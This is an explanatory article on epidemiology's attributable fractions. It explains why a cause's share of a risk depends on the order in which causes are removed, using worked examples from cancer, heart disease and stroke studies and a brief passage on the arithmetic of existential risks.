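# Sequential attributable fractions: why each cause's share of a risk depends on the order of removal

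## Attributable fractions and what it means to remove a cause

A cause can receive a large or small share of a risk depending only on which other causes were already removed from the calculation, even if the cause and the harm it does stay the same.

The tools for handling this puzzle come from epidemiology, the study of how often diseases occur in populations and why. Epidemiologists commonly measure how much a cause matters by its *attributable fraction*, the proportion of a risk that would be absent if that cause had never been present and everything else had responded to its absence. For example, an attributable fraction of 80% for smoking and lung cancer would mean that four in five of a population's lung cancers would not have occurred if nobody there had ever smoked. Richard Doll and Jerome Cornfield each proposed the measure in 1951, according to *Health Equity and the Fallacy of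 Treating Causes of Population Health* (Krieger, 2017), and Morton Levin proposed it again in 1953. *Biostatistics and epidemiology* (Benichou, 2007) mentions as many as 16 names for it, of which "attributable risk" and "population attributable risk" are the most common.

### Levin's formula

Levin, who was working on smoking and lung cancer, needed only two numbers. The first is the prevalence, p, which is the proportion of the population that has the exposure. The second is the relative risk, RR, which is the risk among people with the exposure divided by the risk among people without it. The attributable fraction is then

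p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1)).

If the risk among unexposed people is b, the risk among exposed people is RR × b. When a proportion p of the population is exposed, the average risk is p × RR × b + (1 − p) × b, which simplifies to b × (1 + p(RR − 1)). Without exposure, the average would be b. The attributable fraction is the difference between these two averages divided by the actual average. The b cancels out, leaving p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1)).

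Suppose half of a population is exposed and the exposure triples the risk, so p = 0.5 and RR = 3. The formula gives an attributable fraction of 50%. In a population of 1,000 where unexposed people have a 10% risk, 50 of the 500 unexposed people and 150 of the 500 exposed people fall ill. If nobody had been exposed, there would have been 100 cases instead of 200. Three quarters of the cases occur in exposed people, but the attributable fraction is only half, because 50 of those 150 people would have fallen ill anyway.

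An attributable fraction depends as much on how common the exposure is as on how strongly it raises risk. An exposure that triples risk has an attributable fraction of 9% if one person in twenty is exposed and 67% if everybody is. Benichou points out that this is why an attributable fraction usually does not carry over from one population to another, although a relative risk often does.

### What "removal" means

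When epidemiologists speak of removing or eliminating a risk factor, they are comparing the real population with a hypothetical one that lacks the factor, not describing a policy. Ferguson and O’Connell (2024), in *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package*, ask the reader to imagine a country almost identical to Ireland, with the same demographics, culture and health system, but where nobody smoked. If the attributable fraction of smoking for heart failure is 12%, then 12% of the heart failure in the real Ireland would not occur in the imaginary one.

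In that imaginary Ireland, nobody had ever smoked. A ban that took effect tomorrow would leave many former smokers with years of damage, so for a long time it could prevent far fewer cases than the attributable fraction suggests. For this reason, *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell, 2020) calls the word "eliminated" convenient but slightly misleading. An attributable fraction measures how much of the present risk depends on the cause having been there, which makes it at best a rough guide to what anyone can gain by acting now.

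The definition also lets everything else respond when a cause is removed. Diet, for example, affects heart disease both directly and through blood pressure and cholesterol. In a population that had always eaten well, fewer people would have high blood pressure, and the heart disease prevented this way counts towards diet's fraction. Older treatments are more restrictive. Benichou lists three conditions for reading an attributable fraction as the share of disease that removal would prevent: the estimate is unbiased, the exposure is a cause, and removing it leaves the distribution of other risk factors unchanged. The diet example violates the third condition. The definition that Ferguson and colleagues use drops this condition and counts the knock-on effects as part of the removal. That seems better for causes that influence one another, but it requires knowing or assuming how they do so.

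An attributable fraction must also be defined over a time window. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine a group of former soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear weapons test. Within 20 years 24 of them develop leukaemia, where 18 would have done so without the radiation. The attributable fraction is 6/24, or 25%. But suppose the radiation brought forward, by five years, every leukaemia that was going to happen. Then it contributed to all 24 cases, although 18 of them would still have occurred later in the window without it. The counts are the same whether the radiation hastened every case or caused only six. Over a long enough window, the attributable fraction can fall to zero even for a cause that contributed to every case. Among Americans born in 1860, rabies killed everyone who developed it, but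 the fraction of their deaths attributable to rabies 120 years after infection is zero, because they would all have died by then anyway. A small attributable fraction therefore shows that few cases would have been avoided within the window without the cause, but the cause may have contributed to many more.

### When the fraction is causal

Levin's formula can give a positive attributable fraction even when the exposure does no harm. People with heart disease see doctors often, so a careless analyst could use the formula to attribute a large share of heart disease to doctor visits. In this example the disease leads to the visits, but the more common source of error is confounding, where a third factor influences both the exposure and the disease.

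*Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an invented population in which physical inactivity raises the risk of a disease and also makes hypertension (high blood pressure) more likely.

| Group | Share of population | Actual risk | Risk without hypertension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, no hypertension | 50% | 10% | 10% |
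| Active, hypertension | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Inactive, no hypertension | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Inactive, hypertension | 15% | 30% | 20% |

The average risk is 15%, and it would be 12% without hypertension, so the true attributable fraction is 3/15, or 20%. People with hypertension have an overall risk of 20%, against about 11% for everyone else. Putting that ratio into Levin's formula gives 27%, which is too high because the ratio includes some of the harm from inactivity. Hypertension multiplies the risk by 1.5 among both active and inactive people, but using RR = 1.5 in Levin's formula gives 18.4%, which is too low. This calculation assumes that people with hypertension would otherwise have had the population's average risk, when their risk would have been above average because more of them are inactive.

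An alternative formula from the epidemiologist Olli Miettinen gives the right answer by multiplying the proportion of cases that have the exposure (here 60%) by (RR − 1)/RR (here one third). Levin's version is still widely used, including in the Global Burden of Disease project, because published figures are easier to find for a whole population than for its patients. The error in this example is small, but confounding can cause much larger errors in real data. Benichou cites a study of oral cancer in which adjustment cut the attributable fraction from 51.3% to 30.6% for smoking and from 52.2% to 37.0% for alcohol.

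### Why separate fractions can exceed 100%

The attributable fractions for several causes can easily add up to more than 100%, even when each one is correct.

*On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) gives an example of 1,000 people who both smoke and work with asbestos, 35 of whom develop lung cancer. On the simplest reading of the figures, one of the 35 would have developed it anyway, nine developed it because of smoking alone, four because of asbestos alone, and 21 only because they were exposed to both. Removing smoking would have prevented 30 of the 35 cases (the nine and the 21), so smoking's attributable fraction is 86%. Removing asbestos would have prevented 25 (the four and the 21), so its fraction is 71%. The fractions add up to 157% because both include the 21 cases that needed both causes. Counting these cases twice is correct, since removing either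 cause would have prevented them.

In the extreme case, the whole risk is attributable to each cause. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe yellow shanks, a trait that appears in certain strains of fowl when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one of them and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, concludes that diet causes it. The genes and the corn each have an attributable fraction of 100%, and Rothman and Greenland see no reasonable way to divide the trait between them.

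In the 1970s scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Some critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for most of the 100%, leaving no room for another 40%. The estimate may well have been too high, but this argument could not show it, because attributable fractions have no fixed total. Krieger finds a similar mistake in how readers have used a famous table of the causes of cancer that Richard Doll and Richard Peto published in 1981. Its best estimates happen to sum to 97%, and readers have treated them as parts of a whole ever since, although the article warned against adding them. When Peto reissued the table in 1985, it had a new row giving the total as "200 or more".

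### The joint attributable fraction

A safe way to measure what several causes account for together is to remove them all at once. The *joint attributable fraction* is the proportion of a risk that would be absent if none of a set of causes had ever been present. It cannot exceed 100%, because removing causes cannot prevent more cases than there are.

A little notation makes the comparison easier. Write R(S) for the risk that remains when the causes in the set S are absent, and R(none) for the actual risk. Then

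attributable fraction of A = (R(none) − R(A)) / R(none)

joint attributable fraction of A and B = (R(none) − R(A, B)) / R(none).

Benichou reproduces an example with two exposures, each of which multiplies the risk by nine, so that people with both have 81 times the risk of people with neither. The population is divided equally among people with both exposures, only the first, only the second, and neither, and those with neither have a risk of 1%. Averaging over the four groups gives R(none) = 25%, R(A) = R(B) = 5% and R(A, B) = 1%. Each exposure alone has an attributable fraction of 80%. Their joint attributable fraction is 96%, well below the 160% obtained by adding the separate fractions.

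The separate fractions always sum to the joint one if nobody has both exposures, or if the exposures' effects on risk add. Even then, the causes may not act separately in each person. Pearce and Greenland imagine two people, both exposed to two causes and both ill. The first would have fallen ill from either cause alone, and the second needed both. Removing either cause saves only the second person, so each separate fraction is 50%. Removing both causes saves everyone, so the joint fraction is 100%. The causes act separately in neither person, but the fractions still add up because the second person's case is counted twice, which makes up for the first person's case not being counted at all.

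The same overlap turns up in actual studies, and statistical adjustment does not get rid of it. Coughlin, Nass and colleagues (1991), in *Regression methods for estimating attributable risk in population-based case-control studies*, analysed data on childhood astrocytoma, a brain tumour. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, report the figures for two risk factors, the child's birthweight and the mother's consumption of processed lunchmeat. With a logistic model, a standard method in which effects multiply, and with each factor adjusted for the other, birthweight had a fraction of 0.558 and lunchmeat 0.521. The sum is 1.079. The joint fraction was 0.791. (Whether either factor truly causes the tumour is a separate matter, and the arithmetic is the same either way.)

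Adjustment keeps one factor from being credited with the other's effect because the two often occur together, but it does not address the tumours that needed both. Removing birthweight leaves 0.442 of the risk, and removing lunchmeat leaves 0.479. The product of the two is 0.212, close to the 0.209 that remains when both are removed. Removing either factor therefore cuts the remaining risk by about the same proportion whether it is removed first or second, so it removes less risk when it is removed second.

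Coughlin and colleagues also tried a model in which effects add, and its separate fractions summed to the joint one. They preferred this model partly for that reason. But both models fitted the data well, so the fractions summed more because of the choice of model than because of anything in the data.

The motive for that choice is easy to understand, since anyone dividing a prevention budget would like to say how much of the total is due to each cause without counting the same patient twice. Krieger argues that forcing causes to sum to 100% is an error, and the argument is right about tables that imply one cause per case. But it doesn't rule out a weaker requirement, that the shares sum to the joint attributable fraction, whatever its value. Putting the 21 lung cancers that needed both smoking and asbestos in a separate category would meet this requirement, but then neither cause would have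 a single share. Sequential removal gives each cause a single share by removing the causes one at a time and crediting each with the further fall in risk, so all 21 of those cancers are credited to whichever cause is removed first.

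## How removing causes one at a time produces order-dependent shares

Removing smoking first reduces lung cancers among the smoking asbestos workers from 35 to 5, so smoking's share is 30/35, or 86%. Removing asbestos next reduces them from 5 to 1, so its share is 4/35, or 11%. If asbestos is removed first, its share is 25/35 (71%) and smoking's is 9/35 (26%). The shares add up to 97% in either order because 34 of the 35 cases needed at least one of the exposures.

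Epidemiologists call these shares *sequential attributable fractions*. Ferguson and colleagues credit Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller with introducing the measure in a 1995 article on choosing between preventive strategies. In *Attributable fractions used for partitioning risk and evaluating disease prevention* (2008), Eide treats removal in sequence as one of several hypothetical comparisons. An analyst can also remove one factor while holding the rest fixed, or remove several together.

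### Definition and procedure

Let S be the set of causes that have already gone, and j the cause that goes next. Then

sequential attributable fraction of j after S = (R(S) − R(S, j)) / R(none),

where R(S, j) is the risk that remains when j is absent along with everything in S. If nothing has gone before j, R(S) is just R(none), and the formula gives j's ordinary attributable fraction.

The denominator is always the actual risk, however many causes have been removed. Once smoking is removed, asbestos accounts for four of the five remaining cancers, or 80%. That figure is valid for a population of non-smokers, but adding it to smoking's 86% would be meaningless because the two are proportions of different totals. As a proportion of the original 35 cases, asbestos accounts for 11%.

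Benichou sets out the calculation in terms of joint attributable fractions:

1. Put the causes in an order.
2. Give the first cause its ordinary attributable fraction.
3. Work out the joint fraction for the first two causes and subtract the first cause's fraction. The difference is the second cause's share.
4. Work out the joint fraction for the first three causes, subtract the joint fraction for the first two, and carry on in this way to the end of the list.

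An Italian study of breast cancer that Eide cites estimated that 15.0% of cases might not have occurred if everybody had consumed at least a certain amount of beta-carotene, and 21.5% if everybody had also consumed enough vitamin E. If low beta-carotene is removed first, its share is 15.0% and the share for low vitamin E is 6.5%. These figures are not enough to calculate the shares in the opposite order, which also requires the fraction for low vitamin E alone.

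To calculate these fractions from data, the analyst must estimate how many cases would occur if exposures were removed. In the standard method, described in Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions*, the analyst fits a statistical model that predicts disease from all the known risk factors, then reclassifies everyone as unexposed to one of them. The model gives each person a new probability of disease, and the sum of these probabilities is the expected number of cases without that exposure. The analyst repeats this with one more exposure removed each time to produce the whole sequence.

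This method leaves the other risk factors at their actual values, so it misses any effect that removing one factor has on the others. Ferguson and colleagues therefore use simulation. They set a factor to "absent" for everyone, draw new values for whatever that factor influences (including the disease), count the cases, and start the next removal from this altered population. To do this, they have to assume a full diagram of which factors influence which, with no important common causes missing. Both methods estimate the same R(S), and the results below hold however an analyst obtains it.

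### Why the total does not depend on the order

Suppose three causes go in the order A, B, C. Leaving out the common denominator, their shares are

(R(none) − R(A)) + (R(A) − R(A, B)) + (R(A, B) − R(A, B, C)).

In the sum, R(A) and R(A, B) each appear once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so they cancel, leaving R(none) − R(A, B, C). Dividing by R(none) gives the joint attributable fraction of the three causes. In the order C, A, B, the intermediate terms are R(C) and R(A, C), which also cancel. Each removal starts from the risk left by the previous one, so for any number of causes the total depends only on the first and last risks.

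The cancellation works only if R(A, B) is the same whether A or B is removed first. Ferguson and colleagues point out that this equality holds by definition, because there is only one hypothetical world in which neither A nor B was ever present.

In real prevention programmes, the order in which causes are removed can also change the total number of cases. A country that bans asbestos and cuts smoking twenty years later will probably have a different number of lung cancers, over the same period, from one that acts in the reverse order. Benichou recommends sequential fractions for considering programmes that tackle exposures one after another, and notes that there is little point in going further once the later shares become very small. That advice works best where harm stops soon after exposure ends.

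The proof also holds when some shares are negative. If one exposure partly protects people against another, removing the protective exposure first can raise the risk. Its share in that order is then negative, and the other shares add up to more than the joint fraction.

### How much a cause gains by going first

Two causes have only two orders. The shares of A are

A first: (R(none) − R(A)) / R(none)

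A last: (R(B) − R(A, B)) / R(none).

Subtracting the second from the first gives

(R(none) − R(A) − R(B) + R(A, B)) / R(none).

This is the *interaction term*, the sum of the two separate attributable fractions minus the joint one. It is symmetric in A and B, so each cause gains the same amount by being removed first instead of last. For smoking and asbestos, the gain is 60 percentage points. Smoking's share rises from 26% to 86%, and asbestos's rises from 11% to 71%. The separate fractions add up to 157%, which is 60 points more than the joint fraction of 97%. The gains must be equal because the total is fixed and moving one cause from last to first moves the other from first to last, so one loses what the other gains.

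Benichou's figures for oesophageal cancer show the same thing in data from 200 patients and 775 other people in the Ille-et-Vilaine district of France. Drinking at least 40 grams of alcohol a day has a share of 70.9% if it goes first and 53.8% if it goes last. Smoking at least 10 grams of tobacco a day has 32.4% or 15.3%. The difference is 17.1 points for both. (These fractions are not adjusted for confounding, so they illustrate the arithmetic better than they do the causes of the cancer.)

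Since both causes gain the same amount from going first, the gap between their first-place shares equals the gap between their last-place shares. For oesophageal cancer, alcohol is 38.5 points ahead of smoking on either comparison. Within a single order, though, one cause is first and the other last, so the order can change which has the larger share if the interaction term is larger in size than the gap. For oesophageal cancer the interaction term is only 17.1 points, so alcohol has the larger share in both orders. For lung cancer among the asbestos workers, the interaction term is 60 points and the gap is only 14, so whichever exposure goes first appears to be the main cause.

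If the interaction term is zero, each cause has the same share in both orders. To see what pushes it away from zero, it helps to sort the cases by what would have prevented them. (This assumes that removing a cause never produces new cases.) Some cases would have happened anyway, and some depend on only one of the two causes. The order makes no difference to any of these. That leaves two groups:

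- Cases that needed both causes disappear as soon as either goes, so the cause that goes first has all of them in its share.
- Cases for which either cause was enough survive the first removal and disappear with the second, so the cause that goes last has all of them.

The interaction term is therefore the proportion of cases that needed both causes minus the proportion for which either was enough. It can be zero because neither group has any cases, or because the two groups are the same size, as with Pearce and Greenland's two patients. In that example the order of removal doesn't change the shares, even though in both patients the effect of removing one cause depends on whether the other is still present. Finding that order doesn't matter in a population is thus weak evidence that the causes work separately.

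### When the harm needs both causes

Removing either the genes or the corn reduces a fowl's risk of yellow shanks to zero, so whichever is removed first has a 100% share and the other has 0%. The interaction term is therefore 100 points, the most it can be if no share is negative.

The 0% means that corn makes no difference to a flock without the genes. That is true, but it doesn't show that corn is unimportant, and it doesn't help a farmer who has the susceptible strain decide what to feed it. The 100% is equally true of the flock as it is, with the genes. The two figures conflict only if someone takes each to be *the* share of corn.

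Suppose a disaster requires two independent failures, each with a 50% chance, so the total risk is 25%. Removing either failure eliminates the whole risk, so the first one removed gets a 100% share and the second gets 0%. The shares are the same when the disaster is less likely. If each failure has a 5% chance, the total risk is only 0.25%, but the first one removed still gets the full share.

The order of removal also matters, though less, when causes amplify each other but are not strictly necessary. In Benichou's example, two exposures each multiply the risk by nine. Whichever exposure is removed first gets a share of 80%. Removing both eliminates 96% of the risk, so the second gets the remaining 16%. These shares would be the same if every risk were a thousand times smaller.

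### When either cause is enough

Now suppose that A and B each have an independent 50% chance of causing the harm. The probability that neither causes it is 50% × 50% = 25%, so the total risk is 75%. Removing A lowers the risk to 50%, and then removing B lowers it to zero. The first cause removed has a share of (75 − 50)/75, or 33%, and the second has 50/75, or 67%. The cause removed first now has the smaller share because the other would sometimes have caused the harm anyway.

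The size of the disadvantage depends on how likely the causes are.

| Chance that each cause does the harm | Total risk | Share of the first to go | Share of the last to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.99% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| 5% | 9.75% | 48.7% | 51.3% |
| 10% | 19% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 75% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 99% | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

When each cause has a 5% chance of doing the harm, the order of removal shifts the shares by less than three percentage points. The order matters only in cases where either cause alone would have done the harm, and these account for 0.25 points of the 9.75% total risk. At 50% each, they account for 25 points of the 75% total. In the last row, each cause is certain to do the harm, so removing only one does not reduce the risk.

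The causes need not be equally likely. If A has a chance p of doing the harm and B has a chance q, the total risk is p + q − pq, and A's shares are

A first: p(1 − q) / (p + q − pq)

A last: p / (p + q − pq).

Removing A first instead of last multiplies its share by 1 − q, the chance that B would not have caused the harm anyway. The proportion of its share that A loses therefore depends only on B's probability. If A has a 1% chance of causing the harm and B has a 50% chance, A's share is about 1% if it is removed first and 2% if it is removed last. B's share is about 98% if it is removed first and 99% if it is removed last. Both shares change by the same amount, about one percentage point, because they sum to 100% in either order, but this change halves A's share and barely changes B's.

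Research on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction, applies the same arithmetic to chances of survival. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, consider two independent catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. The chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% increases it to 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% increases it only to 3.2%. The effect of improving the odds against one catastrophe therefore depends on the chance of surviving the other.

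With these numbers, each catastrophe's share of the 98.4% total risk depends heavily on the order of removal. The deadlier catastrophe accounts for 39% of the total if it is removed first and 98% if it is removed last, while the other accounts for 2% if removed first and 61% if removed last. Removing the less deadly catastrophe first has almost no benefit because the deadlier one would probably have killed everybody anyway.

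People do not seem to find this structure intuitive. In one of the study's experiments, 783 people divided an imaginary $100 million among three such risks. On average they spread the money more evenly than they should have and gave too little weight to how likely each catastrophe was to be survivable.

But the risks in that example are enormous. In a discussion of the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, Elga agreed with a commenter that the effect makes very little difference when all the risks are close to zero, and noted that the philosopher Toby Ord says so too, in Appendix D of *The Precipice* (2020). Elga also calculated that if the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small improvement in the first raises overall survival by 10% more than the same improvement in the second. If the first chance is 80%, the figure is about 24%. With risks of 10% and 1%, the order of removal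 changes each one's share by less than one percentage point.

A low total risk is a reason to ignore the order of removal only when either cause alone is enough to do the harm and the two seldom strike together. Suppose each of two causes has a 5% chance of doing the harm, but they aren't independent because a common trigger sets off both or neither. The total risk is then 5%, and removing one cause leaves it at 5%. The first cause removed gets a 0% share and the second gets 100%, just as if both had been certain to do the harm. The same thing happens if a small group of people faces both dangers at very high levels while everybody else faces neither. If the harm needs both causes, the order matters as much for a tiny risk as for a large one.

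### More than two causes

Three causes can be removed in six possible orders, and K causes in K! orders (K × (K − 1) × … × 1). Ferguson and colleagues consider it infeasible to calculate the shares in every order when there are many causes. But many orders give a cause the same share, because its share depends only on which causes were removed before it, not on the order of their removal or on what is removed afterwards. For example, the function in graphPAF's *Calculation of sequential PAF taking into account risk factor sequencing* takes a list of risk factors and gives the share of the last one, conditional on the absence of the others. To find the share of stress once smoking and high blood pressure are absent, the user lists stress last. By definition, the order of the other two doesn't matter.

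When a given cause is removed, each of the other K − 1 causes either has already been removed or has not, so there are 2^(K − 1) possible sets of earlier removals. Calculating every possible share for every cause takes 2^K values of R, one for each set of removed causes.

| Number of causes | Orders | Sets of earlier removals for each cause | Values of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
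| 5 | 120 | 16 | 32 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 512 | 1,024 |

Ferguson and colleagues drew 10,000 random orders for ten stroke risk factors. They mainly wanted each factor's average share, which random orders estimate well. Their earlier article suggested that at least 1,000 orders would be enough. Random orders are less reliable for finding the highest and lowest share a cause can have. With ten causes, the causes removed before a given cause are exactly a particular set of four in only one order out of 1,260. A sample of 1,000 orders has about a 45% chance of missing that set, which may be the one that gives the highest share. Checking all 512 possible sets of earlier removals is certain to include it.

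Checking only the first and last positions is enough for two causes, but with three it can make a cause seem not to matter when it does. In one hypothetical building, a gas leak and a sparking switch together are certain to start a fire, and lightning is also certain to start one that night. Removing the leak first doesn't reduce the risk, because lightning will still burn the building down. Removing it last doesn't either, because the risk is already zero. But if only lightning has been removed before it, removing the leak prevents the fire, and its share is 100%. The same is true of the switch. Lightning's share is 0% in the two orders where it is removed first and 100% in the other four.

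The result for two causes does carry over in another form. Take any order and swap two neighbours, A and B. Every other cause still has the same set of causes before it, so its share stays the same. The total is fixed too, so whatever A gains B must lose. If S is the set of causes that go before the pair, the amount is

(R(S) − R(S, A) − R(S, B) + R(S, A, B)) / R(none).

This is the interaction term for a world without the causes in S. Repeatedly swapping neighbouring causes can turn any order into any other, so the order is irrelevant for every cause only if all of these terms are zero. Checking each pair only in the actual world can miss terms that aren't zero. For example, the leak and the switch have an interaction term of zero while lightning is present, because the fire remains certain if either or both are removed. Without lightning, their interaction term is 100 points.

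### Building the risk up instead

An analyst can also start with none of the causes and add them one at a time. Among the asbestos workers, adding smoking raises the number of cases from 1 to 10, and then adding asbestos raises it to 35. Smoking adds 9 cases and asbestos adds 25, so their shares of the total are 26% and 71%. Removing asbestos first and smoking second gives the same shares.

A cause has the same share whether it is added first or removed last, because both calculations compare a world with only that cause to a world with none of the causes. Adding causes one at a time therefore produces the same shares as removing them in the reverse order. When the harm requires both of two causes, the first cause removed has a share of 100%, while the first cause added has a share of 0%.

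It is easy to choose an order by accident, because asking what a newer exposure added to an existing risk amounts to removing that exposure first. Suppose the workers already smoked when the asbestos factory opened. The number of cases then rose from 10 to 35 after the factory opened, so asbestos gets 71% of the cases and smoking gets 26%. If they worked with asbestos first and took up smoking later, the number rose from 5 to 35 after they started smoking, so smoking gets 86% and asbestos gets 11%. The shares differ even though both histories end with the same 1,000 people, the same two exposures and the same 35 cancers.

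## How much the order changes shares in studies of heart disease and stroke

In real health data, reversing the order of removal can change a cause's share by a factor of five or more. Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke (2009), in *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys*, analysed 2,217 people aged 40 or over from a US health survey. Of these, 279 had cardiovascular disease, meaning a doctor had told them they had coronary heart disease, angina or a heart attack. They studied seven risk factors, including two that nobody can change (being male and being 60 or over).

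Rückinger and colleagues used the standard method, fitting one logistic regression and setting the factors to "absent" in turn. The seven factors can be removed in 5,040 orders. The table shows each factor's share under the two orders they published, one from top to bottom and the other from bottom to top, and its average share over all the orders.

| Risk factor | Share, age first and diabetes last | Share, diabetes first and age last | Average over all orders |
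|---|---|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 54.0% | 13.3% | 30.9% |
| Male | 10.5% | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| Hypertension | 11.9% | 15.3% | 15.7% |
| High total cholesterol | 5.5% | 12.7% | 10.0% |
| Low HDL ("good") cholesterol | 3.2% | 10.6% | 7.1% |
| Smoking | 3.9% | 20.8% | 11.4% |
| Diabetes | 1.3% | 11.0% | 5.4% |
| Total | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% |

Smoking has the largest share of the seven factors when diabetes is removed first, but the fifth largest when age is removed first. The five factors other than age and sex account for 70.4% of the disease if they are removed before age and sex, and 25.8% if they are removed after. The lower figure is the disease those five factors would add in a population where everyone had the age- and sex-related risk of a woman under 60.

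Heredity could have a large attributable fraction of its own even if other causes total 90%, because many of the cases in that 90% may also have needed a genetic susceptibility. Rückinger and colleagues worry that a total of 90% leaves only 10% for heredity and everything else, which is the same mistake that critics made about cancer and exposures at work.

### The average attributable fraction

The last column gives the *average attributable fraction*, which is a cause's sequential attributable fraction averaged over all removal orders. For the asbestos workers who smoked, smoking's share is 86% if it is removed first and 26% if it is removed last, so its average is 56%. The average for asbestos is 41%. The averages add up to the joint fraction, here 97%, because the shares add up to it in every order.

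A cause's average attributable fraction can be much lower than its fraction when removed alone. Levin's formula attributes 51% of the cardiovascular disease in the survey to hypertension. Adjusting the ratio for confounding by the other six factors lowers this to 34%. The average attributable fraction is only 16%, mostly because it measures hypertension's share of a joint total divided among seven factors, whereas the 34% estimates how much disease would be absent without hypertension.

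### Why two opposite orders can miss most of the range

Hypertension's share varies with the order by more than the difference between its two published values, 11.9% and 15.3%. Its average share is 15.7%, so its share must be above 15.7% in some of the orders that Rückinger and colleagues did not publish. Hypertension is third in one published order and fifth in the reverse, so neither figure is its share when it is removed first or last.

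The published shares allow a rough estimate of how much hypertension's share depends on its place in the order. Removing hypertension cuts the remaining risk by about a third in two different positions. After age and sex are removed, it takes away 11.9 points of the 35.5% of the original risk that remains, and after diabetes, smoking and the two cholesterol factors are removed, it takes away 15.3 points of the remaining 44.9%. The other factors follow much the same pattern, with diabetes cutting the remaining risk by 11% if removed first and 12% if removed last. If removing hypertension always cuts the remaining risk by about a third, its share is around 30% in first place and around 5% in last place.

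This also explains why hypertension has a larger share in fifth place than in third. Removing age alone eliminates 54% of the risk, about as much as removing diabetes, smoking and the two cholesterol factors together. A factor's share depends on how much risk is left just before it is removed, and the number of factors already removed predicts that poorly.

The cuts are nearly constant largely because of the form of the model. A logistic regression on these seven factors assumes that each one multiplies the odds of disease (the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it) by a fixed amount, 1.9 for hypertension and 3.7 for age. At the levels of risk in this survey, this is nearly the same as assuming that removing each factor cuts the remaining risk by a fixed proportion. An additive model, like the one Coughlin and colleagues preferred for childhood brain tumours,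 would have made the shares much less sensitive to the order.

The survey also recorded risk factors and disease at the same time. Doctors who treat a heart attack often test for high cholesterol and diabetes, so some of these diagnoses probably came after the disease. This could inflate the shares of both factors in every order.

### What a single regression leaves out

In the survey, 70% of people aged 60 or over had hypertension, compared with 43% of younger people. When the calculation sets everyone's age to below 60, it doesn't change who has hypertension. So if ageing raises blood pressure, removing age first gives it too small a share.

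Studies of stroke have the same problem with physical inactivity, which can also raise blood pressure. A regression that includes both factors holds blood pressure fixed when the analyst removes inactivity, so the share for inactivity counts only its direct effect.

The error carries over to later removals. Ferguson and colleagues explain that removing poor diet before high blood pressure affects blood pressure's share in two ways. It prevents some strokes that high blood pressure would have helped to cause, and it leaves fewer people with high blood pressure. The usual calculation accounts only for the prevented strokes.

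Dropping blood pressure from the regression would capture the full effect of inactivity, but it would bias the results for other factors. Ferguson and O’Connell discuss stress and diabetes using a causal diagram in which stress raises blood pressure, and high blood pressure makes both diabetes and stroke more likely. A regression without blood pressure therefore attributes to diabetes some of the stroke risk caused by high blood pressure, while a regression with it leaves out the risk that stress adds by raising blood pressure.

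### Simulating removals in the INTERSTROKE study

INTERSTROKE is an international study that compared stroke patients in 32 countries with similar people who had not had a stroke. Ferguson and colleagues used its data on ischaemic strokes, which happen when something blocks the blood supply to part of the brain. They sorted the ten risk factors and the background variables into layers and assumed that each layer can affect later layers but not earlier ones:

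1. Background: age, sex, region and education.
2. Behaviour: smoking, alcohol, inactivity, diet and stress.
3. Physiology: high blood pressure, blood lipids (fats such as cholesterol) and waist–hip ratio.
4. Early disease: diabetes and heart conditions such as an irregular heartbeat.
5. Stroke.

They then fitted a separate statistical model for each variable, predicting it from its direct causes. To remove inactivity, the simulation makes everybody active and draws new values for blood pressure, lipids and waist–hip ratio from the fitted models. It uses those values to draw new ones for heart conditions and diabetes, and then draws new values for stroke. Smoking, diet and the other behaviours keep their actual values. If high blood pressure is removed next, the simulation gives everybody normal blood pressure and redraws only heart conditions, diabetes and stroke.

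The calculation also has to correct for how the study recruited people, because stroke patients are far more common in its data than in the population. Ferguson and colleagues gave each patient a weight of 0.0035 and each comparison subject a weight of 0.9965, to match a rate of 3.5 first strokes per 1,000 people a year. In an earlier article, *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals* (2016), Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues simulated studies of this kind for a lung disease with three risk factors. Leaving out the weights made the average fractions 22% to 29% too low.

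Ferguson and colleagues ran their 10,000 random orders of removal with the layered diagram, then again with a diagram in which every factor affects stroke only directly, as a single regression in effect assumes.

| Risk factor | Average share with indirect effects | Average share with direct effects only |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 23.0% | 23.8% |
| Inactivity | 19.5% | 16.5% |
| Lipids | 15.0% | 15.9% |
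| Waist–hip ratio | 7.8% | 7.9% |
| Diet | 7.3% | 7.1% |
| Smoking | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Heart conditions | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Stress | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Alcohol | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Diabetes | 1.4% | 1.8% |

The joint fraction is 88.6% with either diagram, although the rounded shares add up to 88.7%. The totals agree because any indirect effect of one factor has to pass through another, which is impossible once all ten are absent. The choice between these diagrams therefore changes only how the total is divided. Inactivity gains three percentage points from its indirect effects, and most of the other factors lose a little.

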